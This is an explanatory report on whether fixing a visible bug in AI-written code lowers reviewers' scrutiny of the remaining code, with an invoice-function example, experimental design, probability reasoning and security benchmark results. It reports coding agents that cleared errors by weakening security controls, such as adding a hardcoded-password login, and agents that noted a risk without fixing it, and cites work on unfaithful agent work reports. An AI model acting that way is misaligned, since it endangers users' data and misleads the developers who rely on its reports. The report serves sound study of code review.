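# Does Fixing the Visibly Broken Part of AI-Generated Code Make Reviewers Trust the Rest?

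## The claim and how it could be tested

AI systems often write code that mostly works. A developer runs it, finds that one part fails, repairs that part, and then has to decide how closely to read the rest. The failing part contains a visible fault, which is an error that appears when someone runs or tests the code, such as a crash, a failed test or a wrong result. The code that the developer didn't edit during the repair is the unchanged code. It may contain latent faults, which are errors that no run or test has yet exposed. The question is whether making the repair leads the developer to read the unchanged code less carefully.

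### How developers check software

Software is written as text instructions that a computer carries out. In code review, a person reads that text before it goes into use, looking for errors and for passages that will be hard to maintain. The reviewer is traditionally someone other than the author. When an AI system wrote the code, the developer who asked for it is often the first person who can review it.

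An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and passes if the result matches what the programmer expects. Developers rerun their tests after each change to catch any repair in one place that breaks something elsewhere.

Changes usually enter a shared project through a pull request. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes this as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the code) into another. Colleagues comment on individual lines, automated checks run, and someone merges the change into the project.

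A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's files, edits them, runs tests and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. In an example from *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its own agent, an agent told to fix failing tests might run them, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again. People remain responsible for the result. GitHub tells users of its Copilot agent to review and test what it produces, and warns that the code may appear valid without being correct or matching what the developer meant.

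### The invoice function

Suppose a company lets customers view their invoices on its website. A developer asks an AI system for a function that returns an invoice by its number, and gets this:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(number):
    row = db.find_one("invoices", number=number)
    if row is None:
        return {"error": "not found"}, 404
    issued = datetime.strptime(row["issued"], "%Y-%m-%d")
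    return {
        "number": row["number"],
        "customer": row["customer_name"],
        "issued": issued.strftime("%d %B %Y"),
        "total": row["total"],
    }
```

The first line makes a visit to the web address `/invoices/1041` run the function with the number 1041. The second blocks anyone who has not logged in. The function then looks up the invoice in a database, returns "not found" if there is none, converts the stored date into a readable one and sends back the details.

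This works until somebody opens an old invoice whose date is stored in the database as 31/01/2026 instead of 2026-01-31. The line beginning `issued =` accepts only the second format, so the function crashes, which is the visible fault. The developer rewrites the line to accept both formats, adds a test for each, sees all the tests pass and merges the change.

The latent fault is something missing. The function checks that the user has logged in, but never that the invoice belongs to that user. Any customer can change 1041 to 1042 in the address bar and read a stranger's invoice. Two more lines, placed just after the "not found" check, would prevent it:

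```python
    if row["owner_id"] != current_user.id:
        return {"error": "not found"}, 404
```

No test failed for lack of them, because every test requests an invoice while logged in as its owner.

### The claim and its weaker relatives

The claim is that repairing the visible fault causes developers to scrutinize the unchanged code less than they otherwise would. A developer who read the code badly after fixing the date is an example of this only if the same developer would have read the same lines better with no repair to make.

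Other explanations would account for the same security hole in the website, and they are easier to believe. One is that people trust AI-written code too much in general. There is plenty of evidence that they accept faulty code. In a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh, reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), 99.1% had accepted AI-generated code that later proved to contain a subtle bug, and those who read the code more carefully tended to report fewer such bugs. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. It builds a theory of code review from practitioners' blog posts and forum threads, and one of its propositions, still untested, is that AI code looks so clean and conventional that reviewers become less vigilant. That proposition does not involve a repair. If general over-trust were the full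 explanation, the developer would have been just as likely to overlook the missing ownership check in a function that never crashed.

The developer may instead have run out of time. Agarwal and colleagues expect heavier review loads to make reviews shallower. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, likewise argue that deadlines and the effort of careful reading give professionals an incentive to evaluate generated code less attentively. A repair takes time, but losing the same time to a meeting would also make the review shallower, so this effect would not show that the repair made the developer trust the remaining code.

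Latent faults may also be hard to find whatever the reviewer has just been doing. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, review 160 lines of code containing two planted security flaws. They told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed all tests. Among the 33 reviewers who received no further guidance, one noticed that the code could write a user's password into an error log, and seven noticed that it protected passwords with a method long known to be weak. None of them had repaired anything beforehand. In a second group, which was asked to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw and 61% found the weak password protection. This suggests that many reviewers in the first group missed the flaws because their attention was elsewhere, not because they lacked the knowledge to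 spot them. But even in the second group, more than half missed the logging flaw.

Fixing the visible failure might even make reviewers trust the rest of the code less. A developer who has just watched the date line fail could start to wonder what else is wrong, and Agarwal and colleagues predict that sceptical reviewers read more deeply. Any fair test has to allow for that result.

### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

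Määttä and colleagues note that different papers on how people check AI-written code use "verify", "double-check", "assess" and "inspect" for much the same activity. Inconsistent wording is more harmful when it confuses what people believe with what they do.

Trust is a person's belief that a system or its output is sound, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is acting on the output without checking it independently, whether or not the person says they trust it. Scrutiny is how closely a person examines the code, and measures of it include reading time, eye movements, tests run and faults found.

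More trust does not always mean more reliance and less scrutiny. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice in software research of measuring trust by how often developers accept an AI system's suggestions. In the psychological literature they review, trust is an attitude, and acceptance can have other causes. A developer who is short of time, for example, may accept code without trusting it.

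Survey figures at least partly support them. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) found that adoption of AI tools was rising while trust in their output fell. *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, from The Decoder, reports that 84% of nearly 50,000 developers used the tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and that 46% did not trust their accuracy. Using a tool doesn't necessarily mean relying on it, since a developer can use it every day and still check every line. Still, nobody could have inferred the fall in trust from the adoption figures.

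Reviewers can change how closely they examine code without changing whether they accept it. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six proposed bug fixes labeled high or low priority. The label affected how long the students took, and an eye tracker recorded more visual effort on the high-priority fixes. But the label did not affect whether the students accepted the code, and they did not report that priority had influenced them.

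Trust and scrutiny can also rise together. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners four files to review and labelled some passages as AI-generated, although humans had written all the code. One participant, a test manager, trusted AI code more than human code and reported paying little attention to the labelled passages, but the eye tracker recorded more time on them.

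Their experiment also found that people looked at labelled code for longer, about 60% longer for one complex stretch of 25 lines, but did not read it in finer detail. Short eye movements between resting points are the sign of detailed, line-by-line reading, and the label did not change the length of these movements. Many participants still said that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

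Finally, people can rely on code without checking it even when they are willing to read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a participant read a code comment (a plain-language note about what the code does) and relied on it instead of checking the code, which did not do what the comment said.

### An experiment with three conditions

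A developer annoyed by the date crash could trust the AI system less and still skim the remaining lines. An experiment on the claim therefore has to measure how closely developers check those lines, and a questionnaire about trust can only supplement that measurement.

Suppose researchers assign reviewers at random to three conditions. Every reviewer ends up with the same invoice function, in which the dates work and the ownership check is missing. Only the history differs:

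- (a) The function arrives working.
- (b) The function arrives broken, and the reviewer repairs the date line.
- (c) The function arrives already repaired by someone else, with a note describing the crash and the fix.

The researchers then count how many reviewers in each condition report the missing check.

| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| (b) with (a) | The reviewer met a fault and fixed it | The whole effect of receiving broken code and repairing it |
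| (c) with (a) | The reviewer knows of a fault that someone else fixed | The effect of the knowledge alone |
| (b) with (c) | Who made the repair | The effect of doing the repair oneself |

A manager deciding how to organise reviews would care most about how (b) compares with (a). The strict claim also requires the detection rate in (b) to be lower than in (c). If detection drops equally in (b) and (c), then people relax when they learn that a problem has been dealt with, whether or not they worked on it themselves. If all three rates are similar, general over-trust or the difficulty of the fault can explain the misses without the repair being a cause.

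Random assignment matters because careful reviewers are likely to find more faults of every kind. An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), planted an ordinary bug and a security flaw in the same change. Reviewers who found the bug were not clearly better or worse at finding the flaw, after adjustment for experience and other differences. This doesn't rule out that finding one fault distracts reviewers from another, because finding the bug wasn't randomly assigned. The reviewers who found it may have been more diligent, which could have made up for a loss of attention afterwards.

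The repair could reintroduce the same problem. If a fifth of the reviewers in (b) failed to fix the date and dropped out, those who remained would be better programmers than the people in (a) and (c), so the repair has to be easy enough for nearly everyone. Reviewers in (b) should also be able to edit only the date line, so that the rest of the code stays the same across groups. The instructions should not mention security, because mentioning it greatly changed the results in the study by Braz and colleagues, which is the nearest precedent in code review but included no repair.

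Fixing the date takes several minutes, so the reviewers in (b) would start reading later and more tired. Those in (a) and (c) could spend the same time repairing a similar bug in an unrelated file. Everyone would then get about ten minutes with the invoice function, so a shortage of time couldn't explain the results. But making everyone use all ten minutes would hide one of the most likely ways for the claim to be true, which is that people who have made a repair stop reading sooner. One solution is to run the experiment once with a compulsory ten minutes and once with ten minutes as an upper limit, recording when each reviewer stops. An eye tracker would also show where they looked, and in how much detail.

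### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose that half the reviewers find the missing check in one condition, and the researchers want to be able to notice a fall to 35% in another. By convention they accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the experiment. The number of reviewers needed in each condition is then

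n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.35 and p̄ is their average, 0.425. The top of the fraction comes to about 3.81 and the bottom to 0.0225, which gives roughly 170 reviewers per condition, or 510 in all. A standard correction for making three comparisons instead of one raises the figure to about 225 per condition.

That may still be too few reviewers to tell what causes the drop. If knowing about the fault and fixing it each accounted for half of a 15-point drop, detecting either effect of seven or eight points would take nearly 700 reviewers per condition.

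The starting rate may not be 50% either. Only 3% of the uninstructed reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study found the password in the error log, which leaves almost no room for a drop. Researchers can fix this by choosing a fault that more reviewers will find. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 52 of 80 reviewers found SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker enter database commands into an input field, while only 14 of 66 found a less familiar flaw with a similar cause. Researchers would have to test the invoice function on a small group first and adjust how hard the fault is to find.

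Recruiting enough reviewers is the other obstacle. Of the 522 people who opened the link to Braz and colleagues' experiment, 150 produced usable data. At that rate, getting usable data from 510 reviewers would require nearly 1,800 people to open the link. The experiment's groups had 33 to 41 reviewers each, which is enough to tell 50% from about 20%, but a fall from 50% to 35% would usually go undetected.

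## What a fixed fault and a passing test say about the rest of the code

A developer who reads less after a repair is making a mistake only if the unchanged code still needs careful reading, which depends largely on the probability that it contains a latent fault. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a crash, a repair and a passing test should each change that probability.

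### A crash, a repair and a test

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of every 1,000 AI-written changes contain a latent fault. A developer who knows nothing else about a change should estimate a 20% chance that it has one. Suppose also that a visible fault appears in 50% of the changes with a latent fault and 25% of those without one.

They mean that 100 changes have both kinds of fault and another 200 have only a visible one. A developer whose code has just crashed is holding one of those 300 changes. Since 100 of the 300 have a latent fault, the chance has risen to 33%. With L for a latent fault and V for a visible one, the formula is:

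P(L | V) = P(V | L) × P(L) ÷ [P(V | L) × P(L) + P(V | not L) × P(not L)]

= 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.33

The other 700 changes ran without trouble, and 100 of them have a latent fault, which is 14%.

If all 300 developers in the group repair their crashes, the 300 visible faults disappear but the 100 latent faults remain, so the chance of a latent fault is still 33%. The repaired code now behaves as well as the code that ran first time, but it is more than twice as likely to contain a latent fault.

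Next, the developer runs new tests that would catch the latent fault one time in ten. They expose 10 of the 100 latent faults, leaving 90 among the 290 changes that pass, or 31%. The tests would have to catch half of the latent faults to bring the chance of a latent fault back to 20%, and two thirds to bring it down to 14%, the rate for code that never crashed. In the invoice example, the tests could not catch the missing ownership check, so the chance should stay at 33% after they pass. Rerunning old tests that the unchanged code had already passed also adds almost nothing, except a check that the repair didn't break anything.

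The rise from 20% to 33% came entirely from the assumption that visible and latent faults tend to occur together. Other assumptions give other answers:

| How the faults are related | Visible fault appears if there is a latent one | Visible fault appears if there is none | Chance of a latent fault after the crash and repair | After the weak tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to occur together | 50% | 25% | 33% | 31% |
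| They are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 20% | 18% |
| They tend to occur apart | 25% | 50% | 11% | 10% |

Faults might occur together because they share a cause, such as a vague request. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) compared code written from prompts at four levels of precision. Three language models voted on whether each program did what the request required, and the share judged correct fell markedly as the prompts got vaguer. A developer who didn't mention the old date format may also not have mentioned who is allowed to see an invoice.

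The crash and any hidden security flaws might be unrelated if the crash came from a quirk in the company's data that no programmer could have guessed. They might even tend to occur in different code if security precautions cause visible failures. An ownership check that is too strict locks out legitimate customers, who complain, while a function with no check works for everybody. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) notes that methods for making AI-written code more secure often make it less functional, and that a program that does nothing has no security weaknesses.

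The repair itself doesn't change the chance that the remaining lines contain a fault in any of these cases. The standard for the three-condition experiment is therefore that reviewers who fixed the date line should read the remaining lines as closely as reviewers who read a note about someone else's fix. Both groups have the same evidence about those lines, unless the repairers learned something about them while fixing the date line. Whether both groups should read more closely than reviewers whose code arrived working depends on which row of the table is true.

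### Whether faults cluster

The top row looks right for at least one large body of human-written software. Hopkins and Hatton (2019), in *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system*, examined the NAG Fortran library, a collection of mathematical routines that was about 30 years old when they studied it, around 2005. Its maintainers had used the program headers to record every defect. Of the 2,181 components covered in one table, 80% had no recorded defect.

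Hopkins and Hatton wanted to know whether someone who has found a defect should look for the next one in the same component or somewhere else. They calculated that a component with three known defects had a 0.47 chance of having a fourth. Their counts also give the chances for smaller numbers, and make it possible to work out what would have happened if the same 645 defects had landed on the components at random:

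| Defects already found in the component | Chance of at least one more | Chance if defects landed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 7% |

So the defects clustered strongly, but a single defect raised the chance of another only from 20% to 25%, well short of the 33% in the worked example. If AI-written code followed the same pattern, one crash should make a developer slightly more suspicious of the rest, and a third should make them much more suspicious.

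Some of the clustering is probably due to length. The components with no defects averaged 69 executable lines and those with three averaged 132, although the number of lines explained only about a fifth of the variation in defects. There were also no data on usage, and people will find more defects in a routine they run every day than in one they rarely run.

Nobody appears to have published the same conditional probabilities for AI-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) comes close. It counts both the samples with at least one defect and the total number of defects, which gives the average number of defects in a faulty sample but not the chance of a second defect given a first. There is even less data from real projects. In July 2026, *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) described itself as the first to analyze what share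 of the bugs in code repositories AI systems had probably written.

One result seems to favour the middle row, in which the faults are unrelated. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave 4,442 Java tasks to five models and scanned the code with SonarQube, a program sold by their employer, Sonar, that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Models that passed more tests did not have fewer issues. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77% of the tests and had 2.11 issues per passing task, while the much smaller OpenCoder-8B passed 60% and had 1.45.

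This is weak evidence about a developer's situation. At least nine in ten of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but aren't errors, and only about 2% were security vulnerabilities. The figures for issues per passing task also don't describe the working programs alone, since they match the number of issues in all the programs divided by the number of programs that passed. Most importantly, the comparison is between models, so it could have come out the same even if, for each model, the programs that crashed had the most hidden faults.

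### Faults that repairs introduce

The calculation so far assumes the repair adds no new faults. If 5% of repairs introduced a new latent fault, the chance that the repaired code contains a latent fault would rise from 33% to about 37%. For instance, a repaired date line that accepts 31/01/2026 will also accept an American 01/02/2026 and print the wrong month instead of crashing.

A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. Measured regression rates vary a lot between coding agents. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four agents on bugs that need edits in several places. Of Qwen Code's 396 attempts, 125 were improvements, 230 made no difference and 41 (about 10%) caused regressions. Claude Code and Codex repaired the most bugs and were best at reducing regressions. All of these agents are now at least a year old.

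More recent models still break things. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of requests. For every model, the most common first failure was to carry out the request but break something the request hadn't mentioned. These regressions made up 37% to 55% of each model's first failures. Those are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often an edit goes wrong.

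Existing tests exposed 1,251 of the 1,329 regressions in that study, and new tests exposed the other 78. This is a good reason to rerun existing tests after a repair. It doesn't show that they catch 94% of all regressions, though, because the count excludes any regression that no test exposed.

*TDAD* (2026) suggests the opposite. In its experiments, no change that solved the problem caused a regression, though some failed attempts did. If that held generally, a successful repair would be a reason to trust the code around it, at least for the behaviour that the tests cover. But it may not hold for stronger agents, which attempt repairs that the agents tested would have failed. Even the better configurations in the main experiment solved only about 30% of the problems.

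### Passing tests and maintainers' judgment

After a repair, developers often see the same tests pass as before. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes in which agents fixed slow code. Only 37% altered any test file, and about a fifth added a new test case. Human-written fixes included test changes even less often, in 15% of 570 cases from an earlier study. Speed fixes may need new tests less than crash fixes do, so the figures for other repairs could be higher.

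A new test may also pass whether or not the bug is fixed. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to catch this, by running the agent's tests on the original, broken code and requiring them to fail. If a test for the date crash fails on the old date line and passes on the new one, it is evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't check who can open the invoice. Tests of ordinary behaviour can miss many security holes. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that attacks succeed against around half of the functionally correct programs in one benchmark of web applications.

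Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a shared project, ask for more than passing tests. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in which models with high scores on older benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept. Their own benchmark, FrontierCode, is meant to measure acceptability directly. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. Such a change scores zero. Any other change gets a weighted score based on the criteria it meets.

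In October, the coding company Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a version of its benchmark with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at its release and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%.

The share of changes that maintainers would merge must be at least the average score of 49.1%, because blocked changes score zero and no change can score more than 100%. It could be much higher. The scores also don't show how many of the blocked changes had passed all their tests, which is what a developer whose tests all pass would want to know.

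Not every rejection involves a fault, either. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line of a long warning through a new function and the remaining lines through the old route. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the new function could separate the lines. Maintainers also miss real faults. While auditing tasks for the new version, Cognition found a security vulnerability in a project's own code and reported it to the maintainers.

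The criteria for thoroughness are the part of FrontierCode 2.0 most relevant to repairs. In one type of task, the request describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a similar part that the request doesn't mention. A thorough agent fixes both. A developer can likewise use a visible fault to decide where to look next. Someone who has just fixed the date line should check the function that lists all of a customer's invoices, since it probably reads dates the same way.

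### When reading less makes sense

Developers can't read everything closely, and they can reasonably read some repaired code less closely. How much time to spend depends on the chance of a latent fault, the chance that reading will find it, and the harm it would do if missed. Suppose there is a 33% chance that the code contains a fault that would cause ten hours of work later if missed. If a careful reading finds 46% of such faults, as reviewers did with one flaw in the experiment by Braz and colleagues when they knew to look for security problems, it saves an hour and a half on average. If it finds 3%, as happened without that guidance, it saves six minutes. A developer who can only manage an unfocused reading may do better to write another test. But if the fault would expose every customer's invoices, even a small chance of finding it justifies the time.

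Strong tests can also justify reading less. If the new tests would catch nine latent faults in ten, passing them would cut the chance of a latent fault from 33% to about 5%. This applies only to the kinds of fault the tests cover, so thorough tests of date formats justify skimming the date handling but not the permissions.

A nearly correct draft may also be good evidence of competence, because the developer has seen only one small fault in code that otherwise worked. Drafts with latent faults might usually fail in several places, so that only 20% of them show exactly one small fault, compared with 25% of drafts without latent faults. In that case, seeing exactly one would lower the chance of a latent fault from 20% to about 17%. Such a drop is most plausible when the task was hard and the tests exercised most of the code.

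The record of coding agents in real projects gives this argument some support. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes to the changes that caused the bugs, and found that agents' pull requests caused bugs at rates similar to human ones, and often lower. But this method counts only bugs that someone later found and fixed, so it would not count a permission check that is still missing. A model's general reputation is a poorer guide. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's benchmark index.

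The developer sees evidence of the AI's competence when first running the draft, so that evidence can't justify relaxing after the repair. Reading the code during the repair can justify it, because a developer may have to trace the whole function to find the cause of a crash. If that reading would reveal 40% of latent faults but turns up none, the chance that the code contains one falls from 33% to 23%, and a second reading is less useful than the first. A developer who followed an error message straight to the date line and changed it has no such reason to skip the rest.

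## What security studies find in AI-written code that runs

The example in the last section assumed that 20% of AI-written changes contain a latent fault. Security researchers have measured something similar by attacking AI-written code that works. On tasks where a security mistake is easy to make, about three quarters of the working code fails these attacks. The rate in ordinary code is lower and harder to estimate.

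### Testing the same code twice

Most of these studies run two sets of tests on each program. Functional tests check that it does what the request asked for. Security tests attack it, and the program passes if the attack fails. For the invoice function, one test of each kind might look like this:

```python
def test_owner_can_read_invoice():
    log_in("alice")
    assert get("/invoices/1041").status == 200

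def test_stranger_cannot_read_invoice():
    log_in("bob")
    assert get("/invoices/1041").status == 404
```

If invoice 1041 belongs to Alice and has a date in the normal format, the function passes the first test and fails the second. Fixing the date line changes neither result.

A program that does nothing is secure, so researchers don't rely on the security tests alone. They report F, the share of programs that pass the functional tests, and J, the share that pass both the functional and security tests. A developer who has watched the code run needs to know the share of working programs that are insecure, which is 1 − J ÷ F. If 90% of programs work and 25% are both working and secure, 72% of the working programs are insecure.

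### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 vulnerabilities, of which 115 were public and 35 came from Java applications that security experts had based on flaws in their own companies' code. The researchers removed the vulnerable code from each project and asked AI agents to rewrite it at three scales: filling in the missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project, usually up to 8,000 lines.

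The 450 tasks cover seven programming languages. Their instructions describe what the code must do and never mention security. Agents could build and run the project but had no internet access and couldn't see the tests used to grade them.

The researchers checked those tests first. Both the original vulnerable code and the repaired version had to pass the functional tests, but only the repaired version could pass the security tests. They also pasted the text of each repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program runs, and dropped any scenario whose security tests then passed. This caught tests that searched the code for particular words instead of attacking the running program.

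Six models attempted every task once:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% |

Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks but had the least secure working code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed far fewer tasks than GLM-5.3, but its working code was just as secure. So the number of tasks a model completes is a poor guide to whether its working code is secure.

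A secure result at one scale is also a poor predictor of security at the others. Claude Fable 5 avoided the same vulnerability at all three scales more often than any other model tested, but only in 12% of the scenarios.

Longer work did not make the code safer either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns (single steps in an agent's work) and produced the most secure code, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and produced less secure code. This comparison is weak evidence about effort because the models differ in many other ways. But each model generally spent about as many turns on its secure solutions as on its insecure ones. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which took markedly longer on their secure solutions to the largest tasks.

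One of Kimi-K3's attempts resembles the situation this report examines, with an agent in place of the developer. The task was to rebuild the part of an application that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The agent wrote the code, tested it and found that the program reported success when the archive was corrupt. It fixed that and extended its own tests to 33 checks. The code passed all of them, along with all 14 hidden functional tests. But the same file read the uploaded settings in a way that let whoever wrote them create objects of their choice on the server, and all four hidden attacks succeeded.

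The results don't show whether visible and latent faults tend to occur together. Across the six models, 76% of the working programs failed the security tests, compared with 88% of the programs that didn't work. The second figure is higher partly because programs that won't compile fail every test, whether or not their code is secure.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The agents did best on memory safety, which means not reading or writing outside the program's own memory. Even there, only 34% of attempts both worked and were secure. Wu and colleagues point out that the protection is usually a small local check, such as stopping when a list is empty, and that careful programmers write such checks anyway.

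The agents did worst where security depends on a policy the request leaves out, such as which files a customer may see, because they can't learn the policy from the code alone. When the weakness was exposing information the program should withhold, only 0.7% of attempts both worked and were secure. The figure was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something it shouldn't, such as a private file.

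The ownership check missing from the invoice function is another unstated policy, and seven of the benchmark's scenarios have the same kind of fault. The agents made 126 attempts at them, and 124 worked. Only 25 of those were secure, so 80% of the working attempts had the fault.

The researchers retested four models after adding a sentence to the instructions that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, and three improved. GPT-5.6-Sol produced working, secure code on 46.2% of tasks, up from 24.7%, and its code worked almost as often as before. Some of the original failures therefore occurred because the model did not apply knowledge it already had. But the reminder did little to reduce information exposure or request forgery, and more than half of all tasks still ended without secure, working code.

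*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences in how agents work when their code turns out secure. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on 186 Python tasks. On tasks where both produced working code, Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan for and test the hidden security risk.

They also compared GPT-5.6 Sol's secure solutions with its insecure ones, 166 working solutions in all. Security was correlated with writing a protection against the specific weakness (0.47, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), planning for it (0.29) and testing for it (0.20). Security testing in general, including tests aimed at other risks, had a weak negative correlation with security (−0.19).

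The first correlation is unsurprising, because writing the right protection is most of what it takes to pass. The negative correlation doesn't show that testing does harm, since agents may test more when a task is hard. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the labelling, although the researchers hid the outcomes from it when it judged which actions addressed the real weakness. Still, an agent's report that it ran security tests gives little reassurance unless the tests cover the risk that matters in that code.

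Wang and colleagues found that naming the category of weakness barely helped the model they were training, while describing concrete attacks helped more. The hard part seems to be working out how someone could abuse a particular function. After training, the share of Qwen's code that both worked and was secure rose from 7.7% to 19.2% on 78 tasks involving types of weakness absent from its training data.

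### Applications already online

In vibe coding, people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, and often read little of the code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They audited 200 randomly chosen web applications that were online and found vulnerabilities in 182 (91%). The median vulnerable application had six, and they rated about two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity.

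Broken access control, which includes the invoice fault, was the most common kind of vulnerability and affected 64% of the applications. More than half of all vulnerabilities came from breaking a security rule that the user hadn't stated and that didn't visibly affect how the program worked.

Two smaller groups concern repairs and unchanged code. In 100 cases, the agent had removed a visible error by weakening a security control. One application had trouble with its login service, so the agent added a second way to log in, using a password written into the code. The error went away and the application seemed to work. These repairs are a more serious version of the mistakes in the last section, because the developer sees the original problem disappear.

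In another 110 cases, the agent added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it. In one application, it added a check on who was calling the new functions but left 11 older functions open to anyone. A developer who reviewed only the new lines would have seen a correct security check.

Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations behind 70 of the vulnerabilities and gave a newer agent the same tasks. Given a short, non-expert request, the agent produced the same vulnerability in 54 of 210 runs (26%). The rate was 48% for tasks in which the original agent had weakened security to clear an error, though only nine vulnerabilities were of this kind. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the overall rate to 11%. A detailed technical request raised it to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally.

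In 90 of the 434 runs that recreated a vulnerability, across all conditions, the agent's record showed that it had recognised the risk, but it often left a warning or comment instead of fixing the problem.

### How far the rates apply to ordinary code

The benchmark and the audit measure different things. Wu and colleagues chose code that had once contained a vulnerability, and for the public cases they favoured larger projects and more extensive repairs. So their 76% is the rate for places where a mistake is easy to make. Most code does more routine work, such as formatting dates or arranging buttons, and gives an attacker much less to exploit.

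The audit found 0.41 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. If they were spread evenly, a 500-line change would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one. This happens to be close to the 20% in the worked example, but it is only a rough guide. Vulnerabilities probably cluster, which would lower the chance for a typical change, and the count excludes latent faults unrelated to security.

By the same arithmetic, the 13-line invoice function would have about a 0.5% chance of containing a vulnerability. Yet in the benchmark scenarios most similar to it, 80% of the working code had one. The true figure for such functions must lie between the two, and is probably far above 0.5%, because this code controls who can read private records. The task a piece of code performs is therefore a better guide to how closely to read it than any average for AI-written code.

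The benchmark may also exaggerate the problem because it uses published projects. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. A company's private software has no published original to copy. Both models also now have newer versions, which may do better.

False alarms are a problem for studies that rely on automated scanners. The four AI auditors in the study by Deng and colleagues filed 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing faults that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. An agent then tried to exploit each one, and two researchers checked those that remained, leaving 1,186 confirmed cases. Counting the candidates without checking them would have inflated the total by nearly 80%. Mistakes among the confirmed cases would affect the 91% figure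 less, since an application with six reported vulnerabilities is secure only if all six reports are wrong.

Benchmarks that run attacks against the code produce fewer false alarms, but they can miss vulnerabilities. Their tests check for the weakness the researchers know about, so a program that passes could still have a different one.

A third objection is that people write insecure code too, but neither study measures how much. The programmers who wrote the benchmark's original code would have scored zero on security, but only because the researchers picked projects where those programmers had made a mistake. Deng and colleagues cite an industry figure of 3.74% for applications with broken access control, far below their own 64%, but warn against comparing the two because the methods and scope differ so much.

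This gap matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to use AI, but less to a developer who already has AI-written code, because the developer needs to read risky code even if a colleague would have done no better.

### Early experiments with programmers

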